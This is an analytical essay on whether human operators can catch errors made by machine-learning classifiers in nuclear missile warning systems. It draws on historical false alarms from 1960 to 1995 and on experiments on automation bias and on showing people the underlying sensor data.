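Reliabilism depends on having a record, and some questions allow a better record than others. For launches, the record can be fairly good. If a classifier missed none of 300 real launches, we could say with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate was no higher than about 1 percent. At 65 real launches a year, collecting 300 would take between four and five years. Developers would probably have retrained the classifier in that time to recognize new missiles, and the old version's record would only partly apply to the new one.

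The launches in that record would also be mostly tests, satellite launches and regional attacks. A surprise nuclear attack might involve hundreds of missiles at once, along with jamming and attempts to blind the satellites. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability can vary with circumstances, and give the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was not equally reliable at a New York cancer center and a hospital in Copenhagen. Peacetime launches differ from a nuclear war much more than those two hospitals differ from each other.

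The classifier has no record of success at identifying real attacks. Engineers can simulate as many attacks as they like, which is useful for finding faults, but the people who write the simulations decide what an attack looks like. If the same assumptions shape the classifier's training, it will pass the test whether or not it could recognize a real attack. Of the four signs of reliability, only expert judgment and some checks of the software are available, since there is no history of use and no experimental data in the ordinary sense.

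Past false alarms provide some data for training an algorithm. Sankaran proposes using them to train one that could indicate during a crisis that an attack is not under way. This would give commanders a reason to hesitate, and it would be most useful if the algorithm drew on evidence that the warning system had not already used. But the training set would be very small by machine-learning standards, and the next false alarm may have a new cause. A clean record is also not very reassuring when the events are this rare. Thirty years without a false warning of nuclear attack would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of one every ten years.

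Another defect of the record is that the right answer in every case was "no attack," and more years of peace can't fix that. A program that always gave that answer would have a perfect score, so the record can show how often a system raises false alarms but not whether it would recognize a real attack.

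## Nuclear false alarms from 1960 to 1995

The argument about learned classifiers starts from the claim that people rejected past false alarms because they could compare them with something else. The main evidence is five alarms. A radar in Greenland picked up the moon in 1960, simulated attack data reached American screens in 1979, a chip failed in 1980, sunlight fooled a Soviet satellite in 1983, and a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alarm in 1995. The evidence supports the claim well for 1979 and 1980, and partly for 1983. For 1960 and 1995, there is too little evidence of how people came to doubt the alarm.

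These five cases stand out from many routine ones. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine conferences among American command posts from January 1979 through June 1980. Duty officers held another 147 to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two involved real objects: a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit, and one missile that seemed to threaten an unusual area during a Soviet submarine exercise. The other two were the computer faults of November 1979 and June 1980. Duty officers evidently settled nearly all the doubtful cases among themselves, but hardly anything is public about how.

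### The moon over Greenland

On October 5, 1960, an American warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack when it detected the rising moon (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*).

The mistake is easiest to understand from the way a radar measures distance. It sends out a pulse of radio waves, times the echo, and calculates

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

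A radar echo from a missile 3,000 kilometers away returns in a fiftieth of a second, while one from the moon, about 384,000 kilometers away, takes roughly 2.6 seconds. A warning radar must send pulses more often than that to track fast-moving targets. Suppose it sends 30 a second, which leaves enough time for echoes to return from anything within 5,000 kilometers. By the time the moon's echo arrives, the radar has sent another 76 pulses. If the computer matches every echo to the latest pulse, it places the moon about 4,000 kilometers away, well within missile range. The edges of the moon's face are also some 1,700 kilometers farther from the radar than the moon's nearest point, so their echoes return slightly later, which may be why the computer reported many objects instead of one.

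The crew could have used the radar's returns to expose the error, but only if they had thought to test for it. If they had switched off the transmitter, echoes from missiles would have stopped within a thirtieth of a second, while echoes from the moon would have kept arriving for another two and a half seconds. Changing the pulse rate would also have revealed the error, because the calculated distance would have stayed the same for a missile but jumped for the moon.

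It is unclear whether anyone at Thule tried either test. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records only that people quickly understood the report to be false. They had no warning satellites to consult, because the Defense Support Program was still a decade away. Sweeney relays a different reason for doubt, that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York visiting the United Nations. That is a good reason to doubt a Soviet attack on the United States, but it is also the kind of reason people add to a story afterward, so it may not be what persuaded the officers on duty.

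The rule that failed at Thule was simple enough for any radar engineer to state in a sentence, unlike the workings of a neural network. It failed because nobody had allowed for radar echoes from the moon, and the computer's list of approaching objects would have given the crew no sign that the rule was at fault.

### A realistic attack in 1979

On November 9, 1979, the warning display at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack. Software that simulated such an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow fed the live display. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the attack also appeared at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, the Pentagon's alternate center in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based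 missiles.

In an account written for President Carter, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown admitted that NORAD's staff could not immediately identify the attack as spurious. This is hardly surprising, since the scenario was designed to resemble a real attack. William Odom, a military aide on the White House staff, forwarded Brown's account as an attachment to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

The officers caught the error by comparing the display with the sensors. SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, and within 60 seconds officers there had noticed discrepancies that could not have occurred in a real mass attack. NORAD's own staff began to find them at about the same time. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had detected no missiles and the infrared satellites no launches, though both were working. Brown wrote that the officers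 reached a firm verdict in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for the verdict and three for the run of test data.

This alarm is probably the best case for the historical claim, because the false display was believable and the sensors contradicted it. A learned classifier's mistake would probably resemble this alarm more than the garbled one of 1980, because the output would look like an ordinary assessment.

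The officers also rejected the alarm without knowing what had gone wrong. After NORAD had investigated for four months, its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that tests could not reproduce the exact failure. He was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. An explanation would have helped prevent another error, but the officers did not need one to decide that there were no missiles.

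The accounts disagree on some points. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD officers later told Hart that they had seen a very high probability of a false warning almost from the start. That is a little more confident than what Brown told the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists and Brown agree that fighters took off, but the Union of Concerned Scientists also writes that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody raised the alert level of any nuclear force.

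### June 1980: two displays side by side

Seven months later, the lower command posts could check NORAD's analysis against sensor data, which is almost exactly what critics of opaque warning systems ask for. SAC and the two Pentagon centers received NORAD's analysis of all the warning data, along with data directly from the infrared satellites and from PAVE PAWS, the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. For a submarine attack, an officer could compare NORAD's display with one from the sensors. In the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the sensor indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's output. The comparison was weaker for intercontinental missiles because the northern radars that tracked them reported only to NORAD, so the other posts had direct data only from the satellites.

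The fault lay between NORAD's computers and the other posts. NORAD constantly sent messages to check that its lines were open. These had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it never showed the false missiles, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other posts.

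On May 28, 1980, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate Pentagon center's showed 9,000. Random 2s don't explain the 9,000. NORAD began a technical investigation, and nobody raised an alert. A longer alarm followed on June 3. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2023), by Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs it from declassified documents. The sources differ on some details, and the times are approximate.

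| Time (a.m., Eastern) | False display | Reports from NORAD | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | No launches, when SAC telephones | |
| 2:27 | | | SAC orders crews to board bombers and tankers and start engines |
| 2:28 | | All clear | |
| 2:29 | SAC's screen has cleared | | Crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | | |
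| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon, shortly afterward: 220 intercontinental missiles, all already landed | | Pentagon opens a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | | Information is false | |
| 2:49 | | | Pentagon upgrades to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | | Formal "no" | |
| 2:57 | | | Conference ends |
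| 2:58 | | | SAC ends its alert |

The officers seem to have disbelieved the display long before they stopped acting on it. Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the posts were seeing different numbers. A NORAD talking paper of July 1980, *3/6 June False Indications*, also records that no sensor system had detected anything and that the directly connected PAVE PAWS radars had reported nothing. Brown wrote that because the sensors showed nothing, duty officers were aware "from the beginning" that the alarm was probably false.

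Still, the last conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading. Some of the activity is easy to defend. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of an attack, because bombers on the ground might have only minutes to escape. Starting the engines was a minor, reversible precaution, and Brown noted that SAC took it even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so we can infer little from it about what the duty officer believed.

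The conferences are harder to explain. In Podvig's timeline, NORAD gave the all clear 11 minutes before the Pentagon opened the first conference, and judged the information false 9 minutes before the Pentagon upgraded that conference. Hart and Goldwater thought the officer upgraded it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this explanation far too generous. The upgrade prompted Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post, which the National Security Archive says stayed in the air for several hours.

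Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, may have had only telephone calls to go on during one false alarm. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, as quoted by the National Security Archive, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates and the Archive date these calls to November 1979, but Podvig connects the 3 a.m. call with June 3, 1980. The hour fits June, and so does the figure of 2,200, which looks like the output of a chip that inserted random 2s. However, Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November. On either date, Brzezinski could check the report only through someone with access to another sensor.

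On June 6 the fault returned while NORAD was running the same equipment to reproduce it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate center's showed 2,020. The software NORAD had installed to catch the error didn't work. By now everybody had reason to suspect the display, and NORAD immediately declared no confidence in it. Knowing about the fault shortened the Pentagon's conference to about two minutes, but SAC still started its engines again and took 17 minutes from the first false reading to end its alert.

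### Podvig's reading of June 1980

Podvig is pessimistic because the operators put a lot of weight on a display of random numbers even though they had satellite and radar data showing that no attack was under way. He asks readers to imagine that the display had instead shown a situation assessment from a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might not have resolved the question, because NORAD might not have known how the system produced the assessment.

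The first part of this may be too hard on the operators. If Brown and the people whom Hart and Goldwater's investigators interviewed were right, the sensor data did quickly persuade the officers. But the random numbers could still set off procedures, because an officer who is sure that a screen is wrong may have to follow a checklist that starts with the screen. Podvig similarly observes that the checklist had no option for an operator who didn't trust the display and didn't know why it was malfunctioning. The accounts also deserve some caution, since the officers who gave them had an interest in saying that they had never been fooled.

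His point about the telephone is stronger, but it depends on what the person who answers can see. In June 1980, a call to NORAD was useful because NORAD had clean sensor data and a clean screen. If NORAD had instead had a wrong fused AI assessment and nothing else to look at, the person who answered would only have repeated the machine's mistake. That could be worse than no call, since the caller might count it as a second opinion. But November 1979 is a partial precedent for a false display at NORAD. Officers resolved that alarm within minutes because they could ask whether the satellites and radars had detected anything. They could check an AI display the same way, provided that the sensor readings still reached somebody separately.

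Podvig argues more broadly that whether the technology is old-fashioned or a sophisticated AI may not matter very much compared with the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it. If planners assume that an attack could come at any minute, that assumption will shape both the checklists and what officers regard as sound judgment. He offers this argument tentatively and says he has not reviewed the literature on AI in nuclear decisions.

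The changes after June 1980 mostly support Podvig's argument. SAC told its duty officer to compare, under most conditions, the data coming directly from the sensors with the data from NORAD before alerting the crews, which the officer had already been able to do. NORAD also added a display of what it was sending to the other posts, changed the routine message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and kept voice lines open to all the posts. None of this required a more understandable computer, but it did require separate sensor feeds, which are part of the network design that Podvig considers important. A learned classifier that replaced the feeds would change that design, so his argument is less reassuring about AI than it might seem.

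### What Petrov's screens showed in 1983

By his own account, Stanislav Petrov saw mostly the warning system's conclusion during the false alarm of September 26, 1983. His case is nonetheless the usual example of a person who looked at the evidence and overruled a machine. In BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he described a siren and a large, back-lit red screen with the word "launch" on it. The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", then reported four more launches, and the computers changed the alert from "launch" to "missile strike". He described the siren and the lit-up word similarly in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), and told TIME that year that the satellites had reported the rockets "with the highest degree of certainty".

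The warning system already combined many checks into a single verdict. Petrov told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, whose results reached him as one word and one reliability rating. Podvig, writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), adds that the designers were particularly proud that computers made the assessment instead of people. The system used no machine learning, but an officer who had only the red screen would have known very little about why the computer had reached its verdict.

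Petrov had more information than the red screen gave him. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that operators could also view the picture transmitted by the satellite's sensors. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the BBC that specialists who were also watching the American missile fields had registered no missiles. (The BBC calls them "satellite radar operators", probably a loose description of the people who watched this picture.) However, they were only a support service, and the rules told Petrov to base his decision on the computer's verdict even though the underlying data were available.

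The picture was also only a partly independent check on the verdict, because both came from the same satellite system. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, the missile field in Montana and the sun were lined up when the alarm sounded, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. Glare that the algorithm classified as a plume might also have hidden a real plume from a person looking at the picture.

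Ground radar would have been a more independent check, and Physics Today reports that it showed nothing out of the ordinary. But Forden and colleagues put the radars' warning time at up to 15 minutes, against perhaps 30 for the satellites. For roughly the first 15 minutes, the radars would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real, so the lack of radar detections could only have been weak evidence of a false alarm when Petrov first had to decide.

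Apart from his argument about the five missiles, Petrov thought an attack out of nowhere was unlikely even at a tense time. He also knew the warning system unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning the system's software, which the Soviet Union had put into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. The alert's "highest" rating bothered him because he doubted that a real target could pass all those checks under that night's conditions. A regular duty officer might well have taken the same rating as a reason to believe the alert. Petrov thought that anyone else on the shift would have raised the alarm.

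Petrov put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50, and felt relief only when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. He had not really refuted the alarm, but he preferred the risk of dismissing a real attack to the risk of reporting a false one.

Accounts conflict on what Petrov did next. The BBC says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but the same article also says he called army headquarters to report a malfunction. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, but note that the alarm may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since officers there seem to have been calling him for information. Podvig's later work makes it most likely that the alarm went up the whole chain automatically and Petrov's judgment that it was false followed, so his superiors would have had both.

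They disagree even more about the stakes. The BBC says Soviet protocol was to retaliate against an attack. Podvig argues that Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and that the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order later. At least three command levels above Petrov would have assessed the alarm first. Podvig thinks they would have recognized it as false in any case, though he praises Petrov's call and concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

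In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran a computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, and a simulated Chinese attack went to every higher command center. The early-warning army's command post canceled the alert about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 missile command centers, and only one obeyed. Podvig suggests that operators expected faults because the equipment was unreliable. Their skepticism helped them with false alarms, but it looks much like reflexive distrust.

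### The Norwegian rocket

The alarm of January 25, 1995, differs from the others because the rocket was real. Norway launched a Black Brant XII from the island of Andøya to study the upper atmosphere. It flew toward the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometers, which brought it into view of a Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula. By all indications, the warning system generated an alarm.

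Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators, and perhaps not the early-warning command center either. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from the site, so past experience would have been a poor guide.

The rest is disputed. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", a terminal for communicating with military leaders and sending commands, during the incident, but Podvig doubts it. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that the terminals were active that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. The Russian news agency Interfax also reported that missile defenses had shot the rocket down, but Russia had none in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story within about an hour.

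It is therefore unclear who doubted the alarm, on what grounds, or for how long. The radar track would presumably have shown before long that the rocket was not heading for Russia. But comparing sensors, which worked so well in 1979 and 1980, would have been little help with the first question of whether anything had been launched. The rocket had a hot engine and reflected radar waves, so a satellite with a clear view would have correctly confirmed the radar detection. The operators needed Norway's launch notice, which they never saw. A learned classifier given that notice might have handled this alarm better than they did.

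### Sorting the grounds for doubt

In the table, "political context" includes expectations about how an enemy would attack.

| Alarm | Underlying data | Second sensor | Political context | Known faults | How long doubt took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, moon | Could have exposed the error; use unclear | No warning satellites yet | Khrushchev in New York, perhaps cited only later | None recorded | "Quickly" |
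| 1979, test data | No launches in the sensor data | Satellites and radars agreed | None recorded | None recorded | First doubts in 1 minute, verdict in 6 to 8 |
| June 3, 1980, chip | No launches in the sensor data | Satellites and radars agreed | None recorded | Senseless numbers that differed between posts | Doubt within minutes, 32 to end the last conference |
| 1983, sunlight | Picture did not confirm a launch | Radar silent, but at first too early to matter | Only five missiles; surprise attack unlikely | New, unfinished system; suspiciously strong alert | Unclear; 23 minutes to be sure |
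| 1995, rocket | Track probably showed the direction | None recorded | Norway's notice did not arrive | None recorded | Disputed |

The two American computer faults are the strongest evidence for keeping sensor data in view, because officers could check directly whether the sensors had detected anything. They were also the easiest kind of false alarm to check, because the sensors were working and the false data entered somewhere after them. Looking at the sensor data nearly settled the question. In 1960 and 1983 the misleading signal came through the sensors themselves, so a crew looking at the underlying data would have seen something and had to interpret it. A learned classifier could introduce either kind of error. The check used in 1980 would catch a threat reported when the sensors had detected nothing, but if the classifier misread a real glint, the crew would be closer to Petrov's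 position and would have to interpret the signal themselves.

We cannot estimate how reliable human doubt is from five survived alarms. Even if they were a random sample, five successes in five would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45 percent. They are not a random sample, since they are famous partly because they went further than the 147 possible threats that American officers evaluated in 1979 and early 1980. A failure would also be less likely to appear on the list, because a nuclear war might have left nobody to record it. The Soviet record is especially thin. Podvig found virtually no documents on the Soviet accidents and relied mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. We also cannot test whether the same officers would have believed any of the five alarms without the sensor data.

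Officials also worried about failing to respond to a real attack. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who had handled the erroneous data so well could have dealt with a real attack if an enemy had first fed stray data into the system. The controllers' confusion after the June 3 alarm suggested that they might have struggled.

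All five alarms came in peacetime, when there was considerable room for doubt. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political dispute. The political context may have helped officers reject the false alarm in 1960, and it did help in 1983. In a crisis, the context would make an attack seem more likely, so officers would need stronger evidence from the sensors to reject a false alarm.

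## Experiments on showing people the underlying data

Unlike the five alarms, experiments let a researcher decide who sees the data and make the machine wrong on purpose. Psychologists have run such experiments for several decades, mostly on students, pilots and doctors. They call it a commission error when a person follows a machine's output although it is wrong, such as by believing a false alarm. An omission error occurs when a person misses something because the machine did not point it out, such as a launch that a filter has discarded.

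Most of these experiments give every participant access to the evidence and vary something else, such as the form of the machine's output. They can show that people follow a machine when it is wrong despite the evidence, but not how much worse the same people would do without that evidence. One set of experiments on alarms does vary access to the evidence, and its results are the most encouraging.

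### Descriptions and recommendations

A warning system can describe a situation ("two hundred missiles are approaching") or recommend a response ("start the bombers' engines"). Psychologists call the first kind of display a "status display" and the second a "command display."

In an experiment Crocoll and Coury published in 1990, people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them, with help from an aid that was sometimes wrong. The aid's errors hurt performance more when people saw only a recommendation than when they saw only its identification of the aircraft and made the decision themselves.

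Pilots showed the same pattern in Sarter and Schroeder's (2001) study of aircraft icing, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Ice can stall the wing or the tailplane, and the two stalls need nearly opposite control movements, so a pilot who guesses wrong can make things worse. Pilots cannot see the tail from the cockpit, yet in a survey described by Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), 93 percent of 386 airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it.

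Sarter and Schroeder had 27 commercial pilots each fly 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. The aid was right 70 percent of the time. The simulator also shook the airframe or the controls as real ice would, so the pilots had some evidence of their own.

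Both displays helped pilots when the information was correct, but when it was wrong, both aided groups flew worse than the pilots with no aid. The drop in performance was largest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Most of it came from pilots who followed the aid even when it contradicted what they could feel, according to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

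Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people choose which friendly unit should attack which target in a simulated command post. One display organized the information, and three others recommended attacks in different ways. When the displays were usually right, their occasional errors reduced people's accuracy more with the recommendations than with the organized information. When the displays were less reliable, their errors reduced accuracy with all four.

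These results are weaker evidence for showing underlying data than they may seem. The icing project planned to estimate the severity of icing with a small neural network, so its pilots would have been in much the same position as a crew with a learned classifier. But the status display was about as opaque as the command display, because it showed the aid's conclusion about where the ice was without the measurements behind it. The status display helped the pilots because they had to choose the response themselves, which perhaps gave them one more chance to notice that something felt wrong.

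Bragg and colleagues think a command display, which recommends an action, may still be better when a pilot must act at once, as in a stall, even at some risk of the wrong action. They prefer a status display when there is more time, or when a wrong action would be very harmful. By that reasoning, it would be defensible for a screen to tell the Strategic Air Command's duty officer to start the bombers' engines, but not to recommend a nuclear launch.

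### Alarms with and without a way to check them

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which people could check a computer aid against instruments that were always right. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported that 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with the aid. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students with only the instruments. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. They would evidently have done better on these events without the aid.

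The students had the instruments in front of them throughout, so the experiment could not show how much access to them helped. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) varied access in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. Their participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged 80 percent of the faulty containers but also 40 percent of the good ones. The researchers varied how common faulty containers were across five groups, so that the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10 to 90 percent. Everyone practiced with the alarm and then saw how often it was right.

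In the first experiment, 56 students could only obey or ignore each alarm. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Ignoring the alarms was a sensible way to score points, because someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones gets the most answers right by always assuming the more common kind.

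In the second experiment, 80 other students could check the container by opening a heat image, which always gave the right answer. This took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on an arithmetic task that also earned them money. Most opened the image anyway. Of the 32 students whose alarms were real 10 or 30 percent of the time, only two ended up ignoring more than half of their alarms.

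| Share of alarms that were real | Best possible score without checking | Actual score when students could check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |

The scores are the percentage of alarms that students handled correctly. Students scored highest when the alarms were least reliable, because they checked nearly all of them. When nine alarms in ten were real, students obeyed many without checking, ignored a few, and scored slightly below the 90 percent they would have got by obeying every alarm.

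Missile warning resembles the upper half of the table. In the earlier worked example, 29 percent of alarms were real, and students who faced about that rate got 95 percent right. This is probably the best experimental evidence that access to the underlying data keeps people from blindly obeying or blindly dismissing alarms. The comparison is between two separate experiments, but the same laboratory ran both with almost the same task.

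However, the heat image was a much better check than most operators have, because it was never wrong or ambiguous. Alarms also came several times a minute, which kept the students in practice. Checking reduced the amount of arithmetic they did. In the three groups with the fewest real alarms, students completed about 19 percent fewer problems than the corresponding groups in the first experiment. A third experiment, with 60 students, lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, and still only three students ignored more than 80 percent of the alarms. A fourth added a simultaneous task, which did affect the result. A warning crew would have many other tasks during a large missile attack.

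Students also checked some containers that had not set off the alarm. In the group with the fewest faults, the alarm's silence was right 98 percent of the time, and students mostly didn't check. In the next group it was right 93 percent of the time, and students checked noticeably more. The same difference had no visible effect in the first experiment, where students could not open the containers. A crew that could open the tracks rejected by False Track Reduction might likewise look through them more often after learning that the program had once discarded a real launch.

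Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) mention another remedy for the cry-wolf effect, which is to grade alarms by likelihood. The confidence scores that the Defense Innovation Unit has asked for are similar. They could help a crew decide which alarms to check first, but the crew would still need information from outside the alarm system to check them against.

### Looking without seeing

People could see the answer at a glance in the heat images. More often, a person has to open several readings and work out whether they are consistent, and some people open all of them without absorbing what they show.

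Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found this with a simulated space capsule. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the capsule's life-support system and repaired its faults. Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and a fourth group had to find the faults themselves. Anyone could check a diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, usually two to four of them. The researchers had trained the students to do this and warned them that the aid was not perfect. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

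Eighteen of the 42 students with the aid accepted its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without it identified the same fault correctly. Only seven of the 18 had skipped a reading they needed. The other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

The reason may be how long students spent on each reading. In the computer's logs, students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

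The researchers tested this explanation in a second experiment with 88 new students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, the simulation stopped and the student had to say what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four of the other five could not recall the readings correctly. Three of those four said that a flow of nitrogen had been normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fifth student remembered that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but could not give a clear reason for accepting it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 recalled the readings they needed.

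Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Their evidence is good but thin, because it rests mainly on four people in the second experiment. The students may instead have registered the low flow and then misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis. Either way, neither a log showing that an operator opened the infrared image nor a rule requiring operators to open it would prove that the operator had checked the alarm.

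Relying on the aid was reasonable on average. Unaided students diagnosed about 91 percent of faults correctly. Students with the aid got nearly 100 percent right when it was correct and 57 percent right when it was wrong. An aid that was right more than about 79 percent of the time would therefore improve average accuracy, assuming that people relied on it to the same extent whatever its record. An organization that adopts such an aid can see its overall results improve while its staff make more errors in the cases the aid gets wrong, including the occasional case that matters most.

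The form of the aid made no detectable difference to commission errors. Of the 14 students in each group, six accepted the wrong diagnosis when the aid gave only a diagnosis, seven when it also listed the repairs, and five when it would carry out the repairs once the student confirmed. This seems to conflict with the icing study, but all three groups saw the same diagnosis, and with groups this small, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

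Being able to finish quickly did affect how people checked. Students whose aid would do the repairs on confirmation took about 21 seconds to identify a fault, compared with 28 in the other aided groups, and they skipped more of the hardest checks. In an earlier study of nearly the same task, by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), the aid waited a fixed time before acting so that the student could veto it. Those students spent more time checking than students with a less automated aid, presumably because hurrying would have gained them nothing. Differences in time pressure and practice make the comparison uncertain. Still, where the missile's flight time allows it, a fixed pause before a warning goes up the chain of command might encourage more checking than a confirmation button would.

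### Learning from a failure

The aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. When it gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the other 44, who had not seen the aid fail before. It made no detectable difference whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in between. The first group's trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and then recovered slowly, but their checking stayed thorough. When the aid was right, they opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for the other group.

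The kind of failure people experience in training seems to matter. In a similar simulation by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 21 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked more carefully. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a related experiment in which 18 of 24 participants (75 percent) followed a wrong diagnosis. Some of the participants had experienced faults in training that the aid failed to announce, while the rest were only told that this could happen. The experience made people better at noticing unannounced faults but no less likely to accept wrong diagnoses. By analogy, a warning crew that trains on missed launches may not get better at rejecting false alarms.

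A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The later spacecraft results suggest that this may be slightly too pessimistic about training, although the students who had seen a failure still showed some bias. Instructions alone do seem weak, since many students still followed the aid even though the researchers had explicitly warned all of them to check.

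These experiments lasted hours, and nobody knows whether one failure would keep a crew alert for years. An organization could repeat the lesson by occasionally inserting false events into the system and telling operators afterward which ones they had missed. It would also have to keep those events from reaching people who might act on them, which NORAD failed to do with its test data in November 1979.

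### Experts with the evidence in front of them

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists, who examine underlying data for a living. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a standard category for how suspicious it looked. They believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

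| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They could see the whole mammogram, so they didn't need an explanation of the AI's reasoning to disagree with it. These figures compare results after wrong suggestions with results after right ones, rather than with results when there was no suggestion, so part of the gap exists because right suggestions helped. The categories also lack sharp boundaries, which makes a slightly wrong suggestion easy to accept.

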